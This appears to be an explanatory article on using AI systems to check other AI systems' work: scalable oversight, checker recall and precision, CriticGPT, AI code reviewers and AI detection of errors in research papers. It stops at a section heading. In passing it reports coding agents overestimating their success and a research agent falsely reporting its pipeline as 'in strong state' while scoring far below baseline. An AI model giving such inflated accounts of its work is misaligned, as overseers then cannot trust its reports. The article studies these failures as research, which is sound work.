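# Using AI systems to check the work of other AI systems

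## What it means for one AI system to check another

Checking AI with AI means giving one AI system another system's work, such as a program, a proof or a research paper, and asking whether the work is correct. The system that produced the work is called the generator, and the system that judges, tests or audits it is called the checker. The two may be copies of one model with different instructions. Software companies already routinely run checkers on new code. AI safety researchers treat the practice as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

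The alternative to AI checking is for people to read the work, but there is now too much of it. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, double the figure of two years earlier, and that these led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. The server then limited how many papers each person may submit. About 42,000 still arrived in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 in a 228-hour run. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts from a single unreleased model. Code arrives even faster. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code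 at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) every day.

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, and in 2018 several researchers argued that such ratings fail once a task is too complicated for a person to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that AI agents point out flaws in each other's answers in front of a human judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up the training signal from solutions to easier subproblems. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed that each generation of agents help the user evaluate the next. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues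 (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested a simple form of this help and found that people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries of short texts. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) made AI help with evaluation part of the company's plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still builds on critiques and debate, though *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results so far "promising but mixed". In one case it cites, an AI critic did better than individual people, but a person working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

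### The generator's own confidence

Asking the generator how sure it is would take less compute. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with three coding models from late 2025 in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Each model attempted 100 programming tasks, most of which involved changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model then read each finished patch and estimated the chance that it worked. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

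The estimates were barely higher for patches that worked than for patches that failed, so subtracting a fixed amount to correct the overestimate would not have made them reliable. The probability that a working patch got a higher estimate than a failing one was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Telling the agent to look for bugs before it gave an estimate reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For one of the three models, though, this lowered the estimates for working and failing patches alike and did not help tell them apart.

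Newer models do better. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on questions about satellite images, that same chance was 0.79 for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose stated confidence averaged 0.89 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Its confidence was still only somewhat informative, since about 81% of the few answers to which it gave less than 0.7 were correct. A more accurate model also doesn't reliably give better confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the one whose confidence best matched its results. Progress reports during long tasks can be even less reliable than these confidence estimates. *ResearchGym* (2026) records a research agent announcing "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395.

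### Recall, precision and ground truth

Suppose a generator writes ten small functions for a calendar program. Somebody tests all ten against a complete table of dates and finds that four are wrong. That result is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the generator and the checker. The checker, which has no access to the table, reports that five functions are wrong and is right about three of them.

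The checker's recall, the share of real errors that it finds, is three out of four, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its reported errors that are real, is three out of five, or 60%. The other two reports are false alarms. One might be a complaint that the leap-year function gives 1900 only 365 days, which is the correct number because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The missed error might be a function that gives February 2000 only 28 days.

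Either number is easy to improve at the other's expense. A checker that flags all ten functions has perfect recall but is useless. Trębacz and colleagues consider a comment worth making when the expected saving from catching a real bug exceeds the engineer's time spent looking into it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. They therefore deliberately gave up some recall, since engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

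### Why checking can be easier than producing

The case for AI checkers rests on a gap between producing and checking, and a school contest from about 1960 shows it at its widest. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, remembers having five minutes, and no calculator, to factor 8051. Sure that there was a clever way, he spent a couple of minutes looking for it, began dividing too late and missed the problem. Someone who patiently divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes succeeds at the twenty-third attempt. The clever way is to notice that

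$$8051 = 8100 - 49 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97.$$

Checking a proposed factorization, such as 83 times 97, takes one multiplication. The checker doesn't need to know how the factors were found or whether the person offering them is honest. As the numbers get larger, the gap between the effort of finding factors and the effort of checking them becomes enormous. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together, where recovering the primes is practically impossible but confirming them takes a split second.

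Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Yes-or-no questions are an exception they give, because judging the answer "yes" is about as hard as answering the question. Evaluation is easier in that case only if the user also asks for an explanation. Preparation can widen the gap in difficulty. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program.

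Some direct evidence comes from code. Trębacz and colleagues limited their reviewer's compute and found that it still caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the compute the generator had used. The test counted only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it left out any that everyone had missed. As the reviewer's compute was reduced, recall fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people.

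### Where the advantage shrinks

Long arguments are hard to check. A factorization can be tested in one line, but a long proof can fail at any step, so the checker has to examine them all. If it judges each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of judging 100 steps without an error. Models do get worse as chains lengthen. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested leading models from six companies on questions about a folder of financial documents padded with irrelevant ones. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 100% on questions that needed two linked look-ups to between 38% and 71% on questions that needed five. Those models were producing answers rather than checking them, but a checker that has to retrace the same chain must do the same look-ups.

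Simple facts can be hard to check for a different reason. Without a source to consult, a checker needs to know the same fact the generator needed to know. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier evaluation that found models no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at producing them, and another that found models better at producing than at checking on some tasks.

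Claims that something never happens are often harder to check. For example, 8053, which is two more than Pomerance's number, is prime, so there is no pair of factors to multiply. The direct check is to divide it by all 24 primes up to 89. For large primes, mathematicians have developed certificates, extra data that let a computer quickly confirm that a number is prime. Nobody has a similar certificate for most claims about ordinary software, such as "no input makes this program reveal a password".

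In extreme cases, checking work is harder than producing it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, yet no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares such cases to a large dartboard, which is easier to hit than a small one even though its exact edge may still be hard to trace. A cautious checker can reject any program it cannot assess and require a clearer one. This helps a good deal with honest mistakes, but less with flaws that someone has hidden in code that looks simple.

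Judgments of importance are even harder to check, because there may be nothing to run or multiply. The statement 8051 = 83 × 97 is true but of almost no interest. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves a theorem about this difference between truth and value, under the heading "Verification is not taste". Its model has a set of correct statements and, within it, a smaller set of valuable ones. If a generator cannot learn to cover the valuable set unaided, it still cannot do so when it can check any statement with a perfect truth-checker. In outline, the proof is that fixing the set of correct statements also fixes every reply the truth-checker gives, so those replies could be built into the generator from the start. The generator therefore learns nothing from them about which truths people value.

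That result applies to an idealized generator, but the evidence from real models is not encouraging either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a test of twelve leading models on 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had scored for soundness. The models were consistently too optimistic. Judging soundness is also easier than deciding which questions deserve an answer, which comes before any checking of the answers.

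### How much one pass is worth

An error reported by a checker is often easy to confirm. If the checker reports that a program crashes on an empty file, someone can run the program on an empty file. A pass is a claim that the work has no errors, which is harder to confirm, so it makes sense to treat it as evidence and work out how strong it is.

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are correct. The checker catches 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones. Of the 300 wrong outputs it catches 240, and 60 slip through. Of the 700 right ones it flags 70, and 630 pass. So 690 outputs pass, 630 of them are correct, and an output that passes is correct with probability 630/690, about 91%. In general, if $p$ is the share of correct outputs before the check, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly flags,

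$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-r)} = \frac{0.63}{0.63 + 0.06} = \frac{0.63}{0.69}.$$

If recall falls to 30%, the same 630 correct outputs pass, but so do 210 wrong ones. The probability that a passing output is correct drops to 630/840, or 75%, which is only 5 percentage points higher than before the check.

| Correct before the check | Recall | Correct among those that pass |
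|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 70% | 30% | 75% |
| 30% | 80% | 66% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |

All four rows assume that the checker wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. The bottom two describe a situation close to that of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, which succeeded on roughly a quarter to a third of their tasks. In that situation, a good checker more than doubles the share of correct work, but one in three of the outputs it passes is still wrong.

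A pass from the checker multiplies the odds that the output is correct by $(1-f)/(1-r)$, where $f$ is the share of correct outputs it flags and $r$, its recall, is the share of incorrect outputs it flags. If $f$ is 10%, that factor is 4.5 at 80% recall and about 1.3 at 30%. At 10% recall, the checker flags correct and incorrect outputs equally often, so the factor is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

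False alarms matter surprisingly little here. Removing all of them from the first example raises the 91% only to 92%, while increasing recall from 80% to 90% raises it to about 95%. Trębacz and colleagues chose to tune their reviewer for precision. Engineers will keep such a reviewer switched on, but a clean review from it is weaker evidence than one from a noisier reviewer. They rightly warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

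The calculation uses a single recall for every error, but a checker may catch nearly all misspelled variable names and hardly any flawed assumptions. Multiplying again for a second checker would raise the 91% to 98%, but only if the second checker's misses are independent of the first's.

### External checks and AI judgment

Recall depends heavily on what does the checking. An external check is a test whose result does not depend on an AI's judgment, such as running code, compiling a formal proof or doing an experiment. Chen and colleagues draw a similar line between "verifiers", which are guaranteed to accept nothing false, and "judges", which are not. They rank signals from proof checkers at the top, through running code and AI judges, to a model's own confidence at the bottom. Running code comes second because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Across the 1,250 papers they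 surveyed, AI systems that try to improve themselves do better when their signal ranks higher, though they present this as a pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment they describe, models criticized their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round restarted progress.

External checks also have a weakness, because someone has to choose what to test. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software for aircraft that had a formal proof of correctness. The proof held only for objects flying at precisely constant velocity and the same altitude, conditions that no real aircraft meets. Many checks combine judgment with an external result in this way, since an AI picks the test and a computer runs it. A failed run is solid evidence of a problem, but the belief that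 the tests cover what matters still rests on judgment.

Six ways of checking combine the two in different proportions. In written criticism, a checker called a critic reads an output and describes its faults. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* shows the usual tradeoff, in which a critic that searches more aggressively for faults also invents more of them. A search for counterexamples tries to find one case in which the output fails, and a computer can often confirm that case. Replication tests the same claim again with new data or a new experiment, and a more modest version, reproduction, tries to get the reported results again from the original data. Auditing traces a result back to the evidence for it, and sometimes examines the model that produced it. Formalization translates an argument into a formal proof in a language such as Lean, so that a small, well-tested program can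 accept or reject every step. Explanation puts an AI's result into terms that people can follow, so that they can judge it themselves.

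## Critics that review code

Written criticism by AI started with summaries of short texts. Saunders and colleagues trained a language model on human-written criticisms to describe flaws in answers to questions. In one example, a model had summarized a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game. When writers had made a summary misleading on purpose, people who saw the critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

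Their measurements also suggested that a model can sometimes detect that an answer is flawed without describing the flaw. A critic that reports no problem may therefore still have information about one.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review short Python programs written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). One of those programs was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", and it checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a folder with a similar name would get through. For example, the path of any file in "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

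Such a critic is hard to train because the people who grade it may not know whether its complaints are true. McAleese and colleagues got around this by using planted errors, which are known mistakes that someone puts into a work on purpose.

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote, edits a subtle bug into it, and describes the bug as a code reviewer would. OpenAI asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though it did not enforce this strictly.
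2. Models write several critiques of the altered program.
3. The contractor compares three of these critiques with a fourth, made from the contractor's own description of the bug. Each gets a score from 1 to 7 for catching the planted bug, for covering all serious problems, for avoiding invented or trivial ones, and for overall helpfulness.
4. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
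5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that its critiques score higher with the reward model.

Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

OpenAI also added a search step that runs each time the critic is used. The critic generates 28 candidate critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticized. A larger bonus favors longer critiques, so OpenAI can trade precision for recall without retraining the critic.

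### CriticGPT and paid reviewers

OpenAI had contractors write critiques to compare with CriticGPT's. The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took around 50 minutes per program. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's in 63% of cases on programs with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on programs with planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular Python libraries. The researchers expect that some people could still outperform CriticGPT.

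The 63% for natural errors is the more informative number, since CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs. But a person had already noticed each of those natural errors, so the comparison doesn't cover errors that people overlook.

In another experiment, OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique. In 24% of cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the critic had chosen which answers to flag. It clearly found errors that the first rater had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports did not convince the person checking them.

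CriticGPT's main fault was inventing bugs. It produced far more false or trivial complaints than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques covered more real problems than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer invented problems but did not cover more real ones.

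### A reviewer that can open the whole repository

CriticGPT reviewed one short program at a time. In a large codebase, bugs often come from how a change affects code elsewhere. For example, a function that starts returning dates in a new format may be correct and still break a billing program in another folder.

The Codex reviewer, which OpenAI described in December 2025, can open any file in the repository and run code to check a suspected problem before reporting it. Trębacz and colleagues compared this with showing GPT-5 only the changed lines. With the extra access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further. Changing the instructions is less useful because it raises precision only by lowering recall, or vice versa.

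OpenAI chose to favor precision. (The checkers it uses while training a generator can be more sensitive, since no engineer has to read their false alarms.) Its rule for when a comment is worth making can be written as a formula. Let $p$ be the probability that the comment is right, $S$ the time saved by catching a real bug, $V$ the time it takes to check the comment, and $F$ the further cost of a false alarm. The comment pays if

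$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further 10. A comment that is right with probability $p$ then saves time on average if $60p - 5 - 10(1-p) > 0$, or $70p > 15$, which means it must be right more than about 21% of the time. A comment with an even chance of being right saves 20 minutes on average. Other values for these times give very different thresholds.

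| Saved by catching the bug | Checking the comment | Further cost of a false alarm | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 21% |
| 600 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.5% |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 54% |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | never pays |
| 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | never pays |

A false alarm reduces the engineer's trust in the reviewer. If that loss is ignored, the figures in the top row mean that a reviewer could be wrong three times out of four and still save time, which seems to count against OpenAI's choice. If the loss is equivalent to an hour of work, the reviewer needs to be right more than half the time. The bottom row shows why correct comments about style can still waste time. The situation in the fourth row also occurs in practice. In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz described dismissing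 a comment as wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote on its own. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code edit, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer works about equally well on both. That is plausible, but an edit is only a rough sign that a comment was right, and the people in charge of Codex's changes may be less inclined to edit them.

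When the reviewer has less time to think, recall falls faster on model-written code, which is more worrying. The generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so the reviewer may be prone to the same errors.

### How many known bugs reviewers catch

In several other 2026 studies of AI reviewers, researchers had to decide what would count as ground truth. Many earlier tests used human reviewers' comments as the answer key. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed how incomplete such a key can be. Human reviewers had raised 391 valid points on 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Six models reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the models' comments, adding 1,114 valid points. The original reviewers had therefore made only about a quarter of the points on the final list, and a test based on their comments would have counted the rest as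 false alarms.

Against the longer list, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had 39.9% precision and 10.1% recall when it explored the repository as an agent. When it saw only the change and its description, precision fell to 8.7% and recall rose to 42.9%. GPT-5.2 had much lower recall as an agent and barely better precision. Access to a repository evidently doesn't help every model as much as it helped OpenAI's reviewer. The precision figures are probably too low, because a valid comment missing from the list counts as wrong.

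Bugs that people later found and fixed provide a cleaner kind of ground truth. Researchers trace each bug back to the change that introduced it and test whether an AI reviewer catches it there. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this for 174 bugs from 11 Python projects. The best systems, which ran on older models such as GPT-5.2, caught about a third. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team reading those comments would think well of the reviewer without knowing how many bugs it missed.

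*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher catch rates on 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes went in and missed the other half. In its five top-ranked comments, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Each change took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, had caught 47.7%.

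The two studies conflict less than they seem to. All the bugs that Pereira and colleagues used had escaped review. GPT-5-mini, which appears in both studies, caught 33.7% of those bugs and 33.4% of the escaped bugs that Yang and colleagues collected. The setups differed, so the close match is partly luck. But most of the gap between a third and 72% probably comes from newer models and from including bugs that people had caught.

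When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the right file but failed to identify the bug in it. In the runs that Yang and colleagues analyzed, agents opened the file containing the bug 95.6% of the time, reported some problem in that file 80.2% of the time, and identified the actual bug 56.2% of the time. They spent only about 8% of their steps running code, although running code can expose problems. While reviewing a change to a video downloader, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on some of them, and found that the program worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

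Some agents accepted the author's claims too readily. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the author stated what a condition was meant to do in both a code comment and the description of the change, but the code did something else. Every model approved the change. If an AI writes both the code and the description, a single misunderstanding can produce the same combination of wrong code and a confident description.

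The open-source figures also overstate how well the agents would perform at many companies. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large proprietary repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Unfamiliar business rules and much larger codebases may account for some of the rest.

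### Real bugs that nobody fixes

A reviewer of a single change knows where to look, but *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on searching whole repositories for bugs. It used 20 projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and 2,457 bugs that were already present and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent told to audit a whole repository at once found fewer than 1% of these bugs. When the files were split into small groups, the best agent found 20.8%. However, at most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed.

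By the usual calculation, more than 90% of the reports were false alarms. Yet when other AI agents tried to demonstrate a sample of the reported bugs on real inputs, they confirmed about 85%. A person who graded some of the same reports agreed with the agents on 93% of those where both reached a verdict. The mismatch arose partly because maintainers had not finished fixing the bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect bug finder would have scored only 26% to 47% on precision. They also estimate that, at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least ten years.

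In OpenAI's formula, $S$ is close to zero for a bug that nobody would bother to fix, so even a correct report takes more time than it saves. Low precision can therefore mean that a reviewer is often wrong, or that it reports real problems its readers don't care about. These need different fixes, and a precision score alone can't distinguish them.

The agents also resembled one another more than they resembled the maintainers. About 19% of the agents' reports concerned local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, compared with 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a kind of input the program should accept made up 8% of the agents' reports and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. A team that adds a second AI reviewer may therefore gain less than that reviewer's own recall suggests.

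### Reviews in everyday use

AI reviewers already check a good deal of AI-written code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review, and in 208,145 of those the same product had written and reviewed the code. Where timestamps were usable, the median wait for a first review was 4.7 minutes when the same product did both and 1.2 minutes when a different product did the review.

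Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left more comments, on average, on their own product's code than on code from others. This is mild evidence against the idea that they approve their own work uncritically, though a few heavily reviewed changes account for most of the difference. The study measured how reviewers behave but had no ground truth for judging whether they were right.

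*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests in its sample received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. When humans did review, they were often giving instructions to an agent.

Developers reject a large share of AI reviewers' suggestions. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, up to September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments and accepted 36.4%, while the rest led to discussion. The reasons for rejection varied by type of comment. Developers rejected 35.8% of comments about possible functional bugs, the most serious type, as invalid. Comments about maintainability more often clashed with a project's practices. Developers had replied to fewer than one in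 ten of CodeRabbit's comments, so the rejection rate across all its comments could be quite different.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance across 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Adopted AI suggestions were followed by larger increases in the size and complexity of the code than adopted human suggestions. All these rates measure what developers did, not whether the reviewer was right. For example, a developer less patient than Trębacz would have rejected the comment that took an hour to confirm.

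### Relying on a clean review

A review that finds no problems may discourage people from looking at the code themselves. In the same talk, Trębacz said people had begun to assume a thumbs-up from the reviewer meant code was safe to deploy. OpenAI watches for this by tracking how often an accepted change later needs a bug fix. By December 2025 such cases had become less common, so any over-reliance had not yet canceled out the benefit of the reviews.

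The results from Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of how many more bugs over-reliance could let through. Human reviewers had caught half the bugs in their collection, and the best agent caught 64.2% of the other half. Together they would catch $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.642$, or 82.1%. If people stopped reading the code because the agent had reviewed it, the agent alone would catch 71.9%. The share of bugs getting through would rise from 17.9% to 28.1%, an increase of more than half.

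Even the 82.1% holds only if people who read an AI review still find everything they would have found without it, and a controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite gives some reason to doubt that they do. Expert developers who received AI reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to the places the AI had commented on. Yang and colleagues would let AI review code without a person only when the change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm.

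### Critics that steer an agent as it works

A critic can review code before it is finished. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to check a coding agent's work every five or ten steps. The critic identifies a mistake, such as repeating a command that has already failed, and suggests a new direction in a sentence or two. On one task, the agent's editing commands kept inserting extra copies of the same code. The critic identified the repetition and recommended another way to make the edit, and the agent then solved the task.

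The training resembles CriticGPT's, with a model in place of the contractors. The small critic first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. After this step, only 29% of its critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Opus 4.6's. It then wrote ten critiques for each situation, and Opus 4.6 picked the best and the worst. Further training made critiques like the best ones more likely.

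Hidden tests determined whether the agents had solved their tasks, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the critiques. The small critics raised the share of solved tasks for all six agents, by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. The largest gain was from 21.6% to 37.6%. Some runs also cost less because the agent needed fewer steps. All six agents were weak by late-2026 standards and often got stuck, so a stronger agent might gain less.

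The critics gave only general direction, even though this meant the agent solved fewer tasks. In a trial on 50 tasks with Opus 4.6 itself as the critic, the agent solved 32 when the critic could suggest exact code and 22 when it could not. But with exact suggestions, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic in 23 of the 50 tasks, compared with one task when the critic gave only general direction. A critic that supplies that much of the code acts as a second generator, and its code needs checking too. When the critic offered several possible fixes without choosing between them, the agent tended to pick a wrong one and submit it confidently.

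## AI systems that look for errors in research papers

A checker cannot test most of a research paper by running it, as it could with a program. A paper is an argument in prose, with tables, formulas and figures that should agree with one another and with data the authors may not have shared. Researchers automated small parts of the checking before language models existed. FORRT's *Error detection*, a glossary entry from a group that teaches open research methods, mentions tests for p-values that do not match the reported statistics and for averages that are impossible given the sample size. For example, if 25 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported average of 3.47 is wrong. Such tests are very reliable, but each covers only one kind of error. A language model can look for errors that nobody has written a rule for, although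 some of the errors it reports will not be real.

### From a paper to a list of suspected errors

The economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give an example of what a checker has to examine. An AI-written paper reports using US Census Bureau data and a particular type of regression, and finding that a policy had a positive effect of 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. This p-value means that an effect at least this large would appear only 2% of the time if the policy did nothing.

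Each part of that claim is either right or wrong. A checker with access to the code can see whether the program downloads Census data and whether it runs the regression that the paper describes. It can compare the 15 in the text with the number in the results table. It can also check that the statistics are consistent with each other. An effect of 15 with a p-value of 0.02 implies a standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, of about 6.4. If the table gives a standard error of 10, the p-value should be about 0.13, and the evidence is much weaker than the paper claims.

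Most checkers first list everything suspicious and then filter the list. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents such a checker for machine-learning papers. GPT-5 reads the PDF and lists objective mistakes, such as miscalculations, invalid steps in proofs and tables that contradict the text. A second copy of GPT-5 rechecks each item, removes any it considers false alarms, and marks the errors that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. A smaller model sorts the errors by type, and a final step proposes a correction or answers "No immediate fix". The instructions rule out comments on novelty, writing quality and the design of experiments. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50.

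The first model can list doubtful cases because the second model will check them. But the second model cannot recover a real error that the first left out, and it may discard some real errors.

Some newer systems filter suspected errors more aggressively. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026) describes an AI audit of 138 economics papers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately examined each paper, along with its appendices and data, and recomputed the main numbers from the authors' own files. A third agent tried to refute each reported problem, discarded the ones it refuted, and searched for problems that both models had missed. The output is still a list of suspected errors that people have to confirm.

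### Planted errors and real errors

To measure recall, researchers need papers with known errors. They can plant the errors themselves or collect papers in which somebody has found a real one.

Researchers can test an AI checker by planting errors in papers, which gives them as many errors as they want in known places. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, each invalidating a key claim, and produced 713 pairs of paper and error. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of their team had co-written. Their checker found 60% of the errors, including two-thirds of the mathematical ones but only just over half of the wrong cross-references.

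Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because an error edited into a finished paper often contradicts something else in the paper. An author who misunderstands a method may write the whole paper to fit the misunderstanding, leaving no contradiction to find. *SciReview* tries to make planted errors more natural by having experts in each field write them. The experts plant conceptual mistakes that look plausible in context but have serious consequences, and they avoid any that a simple lookup would expose.

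Precision is also hard to measure with planted errors, because a checker that reports something other than the planted error may have found a real mistake in the original paper.

Real errors avoid the problem of unnaturalness. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used papers withdrawn from arXiv by their authors, who can leave a comment explaining why. They started with 6,018 papers withdrawn for critical errors, but many of the comments were no more specific than "some mistakes". Filtering left 1,225 papers, and the researchers tested five models on 245 of them.

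Each model could report up to five problems per paper. It scored a hit if two AI judges both agreed that one of those problems was the error the author had described. OpenAI's o3 did best, with hits on 48% of papers when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the source file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 65% of the PDFs and scored hits on only 11%.

The hit rate depended heavily on the judge. o3 would have scored hits on 80% of the PDFs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, and on 50% with o3 itself as the only judge. In one case, a checker had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, and the author's comment mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. Requiring both judges to agree gave a more cautious score, but that score still came from AI judges.

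Withdrawal comments usually mention only one error, so they are incomplete lists of a paper's errors, just as human reviewers' comments are incomplete lists of the errors in code. Zhang and Abernethy also removed papers whose errors a reader probably could not detect from the manuscript, such as bugs in the code, unreliable raw data or a mistake in work the paper relied on. The 51% is therefore a share of the errors visible in the manuscript, and o3 would presumably have found a smaller share of all errors that lead to withdrawal.

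*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 errors from 83 published papers, and the results were lower still. No model found more than about 21% of the errors. Each was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and the researchers checked them with the papers' authors.

Another problem with testing models on real errors is that a model may have seen the correction during training. The economist Alexis Akira Toda raised this concern after asking several AI models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped identify or correct. According to Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Seeing the corrections would have made the models look better, so it cannot explain their poor results. But the sample was small and included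 only theory papers.

### The CRED benchmark

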